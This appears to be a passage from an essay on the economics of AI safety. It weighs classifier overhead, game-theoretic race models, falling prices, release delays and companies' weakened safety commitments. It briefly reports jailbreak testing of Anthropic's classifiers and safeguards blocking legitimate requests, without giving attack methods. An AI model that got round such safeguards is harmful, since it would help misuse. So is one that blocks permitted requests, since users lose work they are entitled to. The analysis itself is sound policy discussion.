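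The four systems also guarded three different Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5), and the researchers changed the questions and the prize rules over time. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on who searches for them. Paid participants found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the prize programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

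Google held accuracy on a fixed set of test prompts constant, which is a weaker standard. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. For a filter meant to stop determined people, a ten-thousandfold saving at equal accuracy is much less impressive than a 29-fold saving at roughly equal resistance to attack.

The falling overhead supports one version of the claim that safety is cheap, because a developer can now run a filter against a few categories of weapons help for about 1% more computation. That figure excludes the 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, the work of the staff who built four versions of it, and the legitimate requests it blocks. The overhead may also rise again. New attacks forced Anthropic to move to the exchange filter, which at first increased computation by half. If attackers got past the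 probe and Anthropic had to send 20% of traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5%, the overhead would rise from about 1% to nearly 4%.

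## When does a small cost become a competitive disadvantage?

A small cost becomes a competitive disadvantage when rivals avoid it, customers can easily switch to those rivals, and being slightly behind is expensive.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If half of that revenue paid for the computation behind customers' answers (my assumption, for illustration), a new safeguard that added 1% to the computation would lower the margin to 10.5%. One that added 23.7%, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, would turn the profit into a small loss. If every developer had to add the same safeguard, they could all recover much of the money by raising their prices, but a company that added it alone might lose customers if it raised its prices.

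How many customers a developer would lose by adding a safeguard depends on what else they can buy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this Chinese model costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 on a general index of ability, against 58 for Opus. Customers who choose Opus already pay twice as much, so a safeguard that raised the price by another 1% would be unlikely to change their minds. But a safeguard that lowered Opus's score by three points would remove the model's lead on that index.

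In an ordinary market, a developer that falls a few weeks behind loses some sales and can try again with its next model. If the first developer to reach some level of AI wins a permanent advantage, the same delay could leave it permanently behind.

### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that extreme case. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

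A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of $n$ teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ more to it than a rival's win. But its AI is now more likely to fail in the $1/n$ of races that it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

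$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For two bitter rivals with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, the formula gives a safety level of $s = 0.5$. Each team wins half the time and half of the wins end in disaster, so each has a 25% chance of success. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance. But they can't rely on each other to do so, because a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would win 59.5% of races and succeed in about 54%.

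The table gives the risk of disaster at $\mu = 1$, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the risk here. So does more information, which surprised the researchers. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader goes just fast enough that the second team can't overtake it by cutting corners. If its lead in capability is $\Delta$ and the enmity between teams is $e$, its safety level is only $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival ($e = 1$), that is 30%.

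The formula for uninformed teams also gives a rough estimate of how small the cost must be for teams to take full precautions. Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, and capabilities range over $\mu$ points. Teams take full precautions only if the cost is at most $1/(en)$ of that range. For bitter rivals, this limit is a half with two teams, a fifth with five and a twentieth with twenty. A technical cost that is harmless in a race with few teams could therefore become dangerous as more teams join.

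This race differs somewhat from the one real AI companies are in. Those companies sell products every month, can earn a lot from second place, and don't know how much risk each precaution removes. I would use the model to see which conditions make a cost matter, but I wouldn't treat its percentages as forecasts.

### Cheaper computing can make a race more dangerous

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a gentler contest, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A slightly weaker system is then only slightly less likely to win. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

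$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive its work is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly extra computation helps. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues treat a high $\theta$ as a large safety tax. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

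Their main result is that, for identical developers, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, and cheaper chips let a developer quadruple the computing it uses for performance and for safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by four, so overall they halve. Odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, become 2 to 1, or 67%. If $\theta$ were 0.5, the same increase in computing would raise the chance from 80% to 85%.

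The example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers in the model can change it. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer and checked their claims over many combinations of values. They call the results robust observations rather than strict mathematical proofs.

They also found that a large enough subsidy can put one developer so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer has to hurry, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. In many of their cases, it was better to subsidize the developer that feared a disaster less, because subsidizing the more worried one led its rival to cut corners to keep up. A modest advantage for the most careful company therefore doesn't necessarily make the race safer.

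### A month of falling prices

The price of AI has been falling so fast that an overhead can look trivial beside it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the number of months it takes to cancel an overhead $h$ is

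$$\frac{12 \ln(1+h)}{\ln 13}.$$

With an overhead of 23.7%, a customer who waits one month can get an answer with the safeguard for what an answer without it costs today.

Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, found that the price of a newly reached score fell at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, which slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

| Overhead | Newly reached score | Average | Two years later |
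|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 days | 1.4 days | 2.3 days |
| 23.7% | 18 days | 30 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 59 days | 99 days | 163 days |

Progress lowers rivals' prices too. If two companies' costs both drop 13-fold in a year and only one runs the safeguard, that company's system still costs 23.7% more to run than its rival's. We can use the comparison with progress to work out how long society would have to wait for a safe system at the price of today's unsafe one, but not whether the company offering it can keep its customers.

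The objection is strongest when customers compare prices closely. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents and the safeguard adds 2.37 cents. After a year of average price falls, the answer costs 0.77 cents and the safeguard adds 0.18 cents. A law firm that spends an hour of a lawyer's time checking each answer won't care about either amount. But a company that responds to the lower price by buying 13 times as many answers pays the same total as before, and the safeguard is still the same share of it.

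Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They suggest that prices drop fastest at first partly because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition removes it. During that period, a company with an overhead could absorb it by accepting a smaller premium. The company has less room to do this once competition has driven prices close to costs.

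### Weeks of delay

Falling prices don't make up for a late release in the same way, because a rival can use the time to catch up. Leike's time-to-deployment tax may therefore matter more than a few per cent of extra computation.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best closed models stay ahead of models that anyone can download. On November 4, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

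If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1 by another four weeks, Kimi would have been 36 days behind at its release instead of 64. A four-week delay uses up 30% of the three-month lead.

Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, so a four-week delay would use up 23% of the lead. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. The difference could be because open-weight developers have tuned their models to the public tests. If the private tests are closer to what customers need, a four-week delay uses up only about a tenth of the lead.

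The lead over other closed developers can be much shorter. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from three different companies, all scored 53 on the index that Willison quotes, so none of the three had a lead on that index to give up for safety.

Repeated delays can also add up if each model has to wait for the previous one. If safety checks hold back four releases a year by four weeks each, the company falls 16 weeks behind in a year, which is more than Raschka's three months. If work on the next model continues on schedule during the checks, each release is only four weeks late.

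The measured lead starts at a model's public release, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that delays a release therefore gives up sales and publicity but not necessarily its technical lead. It can keep using the withheld model for its own research, and Leike argued that such internal use has no customers who could leave.

### How companies respond

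Companies' own safety policies make their level of caution depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment.

Anthropic once said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it "will pause training until" safeguards were in place if its models crossed certain thresholds. *Longitudinal review*, a critical account of the company, reports that the February 2026 revision turned key safety objectives from hard commitments into public goals. Anthropic said that parts of its earlier reasoning about how the policy would bring change hadn't worked. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026),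 the new version says that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the industry acts collectively.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* concludes that competition had made Anthropic's pledge to pause a liability. The race models predict this, since a promise to stop puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when no competitor has made it. Anthropic may still be spending as much on precautions after weakening the pledge, but customers and governments can no longer count on the pause in the same way.

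Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose the risks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence of caution, because companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

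The filing is more informative about competition. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would slow its most advanced development only if the whole industry did. The company also says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That could be true, since a company selling shares has a reason to sound profitable. The filing is therefore an uncertain guide to what Anthropic would do under pressure.

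Going public may add to the competitive pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could judge Anthropic slow and "too safe" even if it had made the right decision. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the same problem across the industry in September. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and leading developers must outpace competitors to earn a return on their share. They must also keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper.

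Developers already compete over how rarely their safeguards interfere. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate tasks. Anthropic was then advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. A company would advertise this only if it thought customers cared about being blocked.

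It is harder to tell whether safeguards have cost Anthropic much revenue. Mowshowitz says the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and mentions problems with Fable's data retention, the poor reception of several Opus models, and the strength of Astra. Only the data retention problems look like a possible cost of safety, since Anthropic keeps some customer data to look for misuse. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter.

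Companies also appear to accept delays. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

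Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Both companies have so far held back some models, but that doesn't rule out what the employees fear. The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies knows how much revenue they have given up. The November report also describes a debate over keeping the best models for internal use. A company that did this would lose sales but keep its advantage in research. Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

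### When safety attracts customers

A safeguard can also save a company money. Suppose it costs 1% of a year's revenue and a serious incident would cost 20%. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least 5 percentage points.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists how such an incident could hurt an AI company: legal liability, tighter regulation, more spending on security, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. The analyst expects the danger to grow as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems, and calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. A bank that lets an agent move money has a good reason to pay more for one that follows its instructions.

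This works best when customers suffer from unsafe products and can tell which products are safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. In such a market, $\theta$ can be low or even negative, because only safe systems perform well. Customers can't so easily tell whether a chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon, and they usually wouldn't be the victims.

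If an incident would cost other people five times what it costs the company, the total loss in the example is 120% of a year's revenue. The safeguard would then be worth having if it reduced the risk by 0.8 percentage points, but the company has no financial reason to adopt it until the reduction reaches 5 points. Liability for the harm would remove that difference, at least for harms small enough for the company to pay, but no fine or lawsuit could make a company pay for a disaster that destroyed it along with everyone else.

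Even a rival with a cheaper product may give up some capability for safety. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A closed developer that limits the same ability is therefore at less of a disadvantage than if open-weight developers did nothing. But Moonshot can't put a filter around copies that other people run, so it avoids the cost of running one.

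### Rules that bind every developer

If a safety measure puts a developer at a disadvantage because of competition, a rule that requires it of everyone can remove most of that disadvantage. In the race between two bitter rivals, each has a 25% chance of success when both choose their own level of safety. A rule that enforced full precautions would raise each rival's chance to 50%, so both should want it.

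The risk of a competitive disadvantage may explain why companies that won't slow down alone ask for limits on everybody. According to Mills's November report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Asking for universal limits can also be an excuse, because a company that waits for everyone to agree may never have to act. It can also be an attempt to burden smaller competitors, since a compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million.

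The rule has to require the precaution itself. A tax on computing power would also raise everyone's costs equally, but by Jensen and colleagues' result it makes disaster less likely only if $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. Below that level, more expensive computing would leave developers with less safety. Someone must also check compliance, because in the race model a team still gains by cutting its safety to 0.9 while its rival takes full precautions.

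National rules equalize costs only among the companies they cover. Jensen and colleagues note that a country may regulate too little to outcompete others, and President Trump said in September that he wouldn't slow AI down. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. If an American rule covered only American developers, customers could still download the Chinese model. Its developer would bear only the safety costs it chose or its own government imposed.
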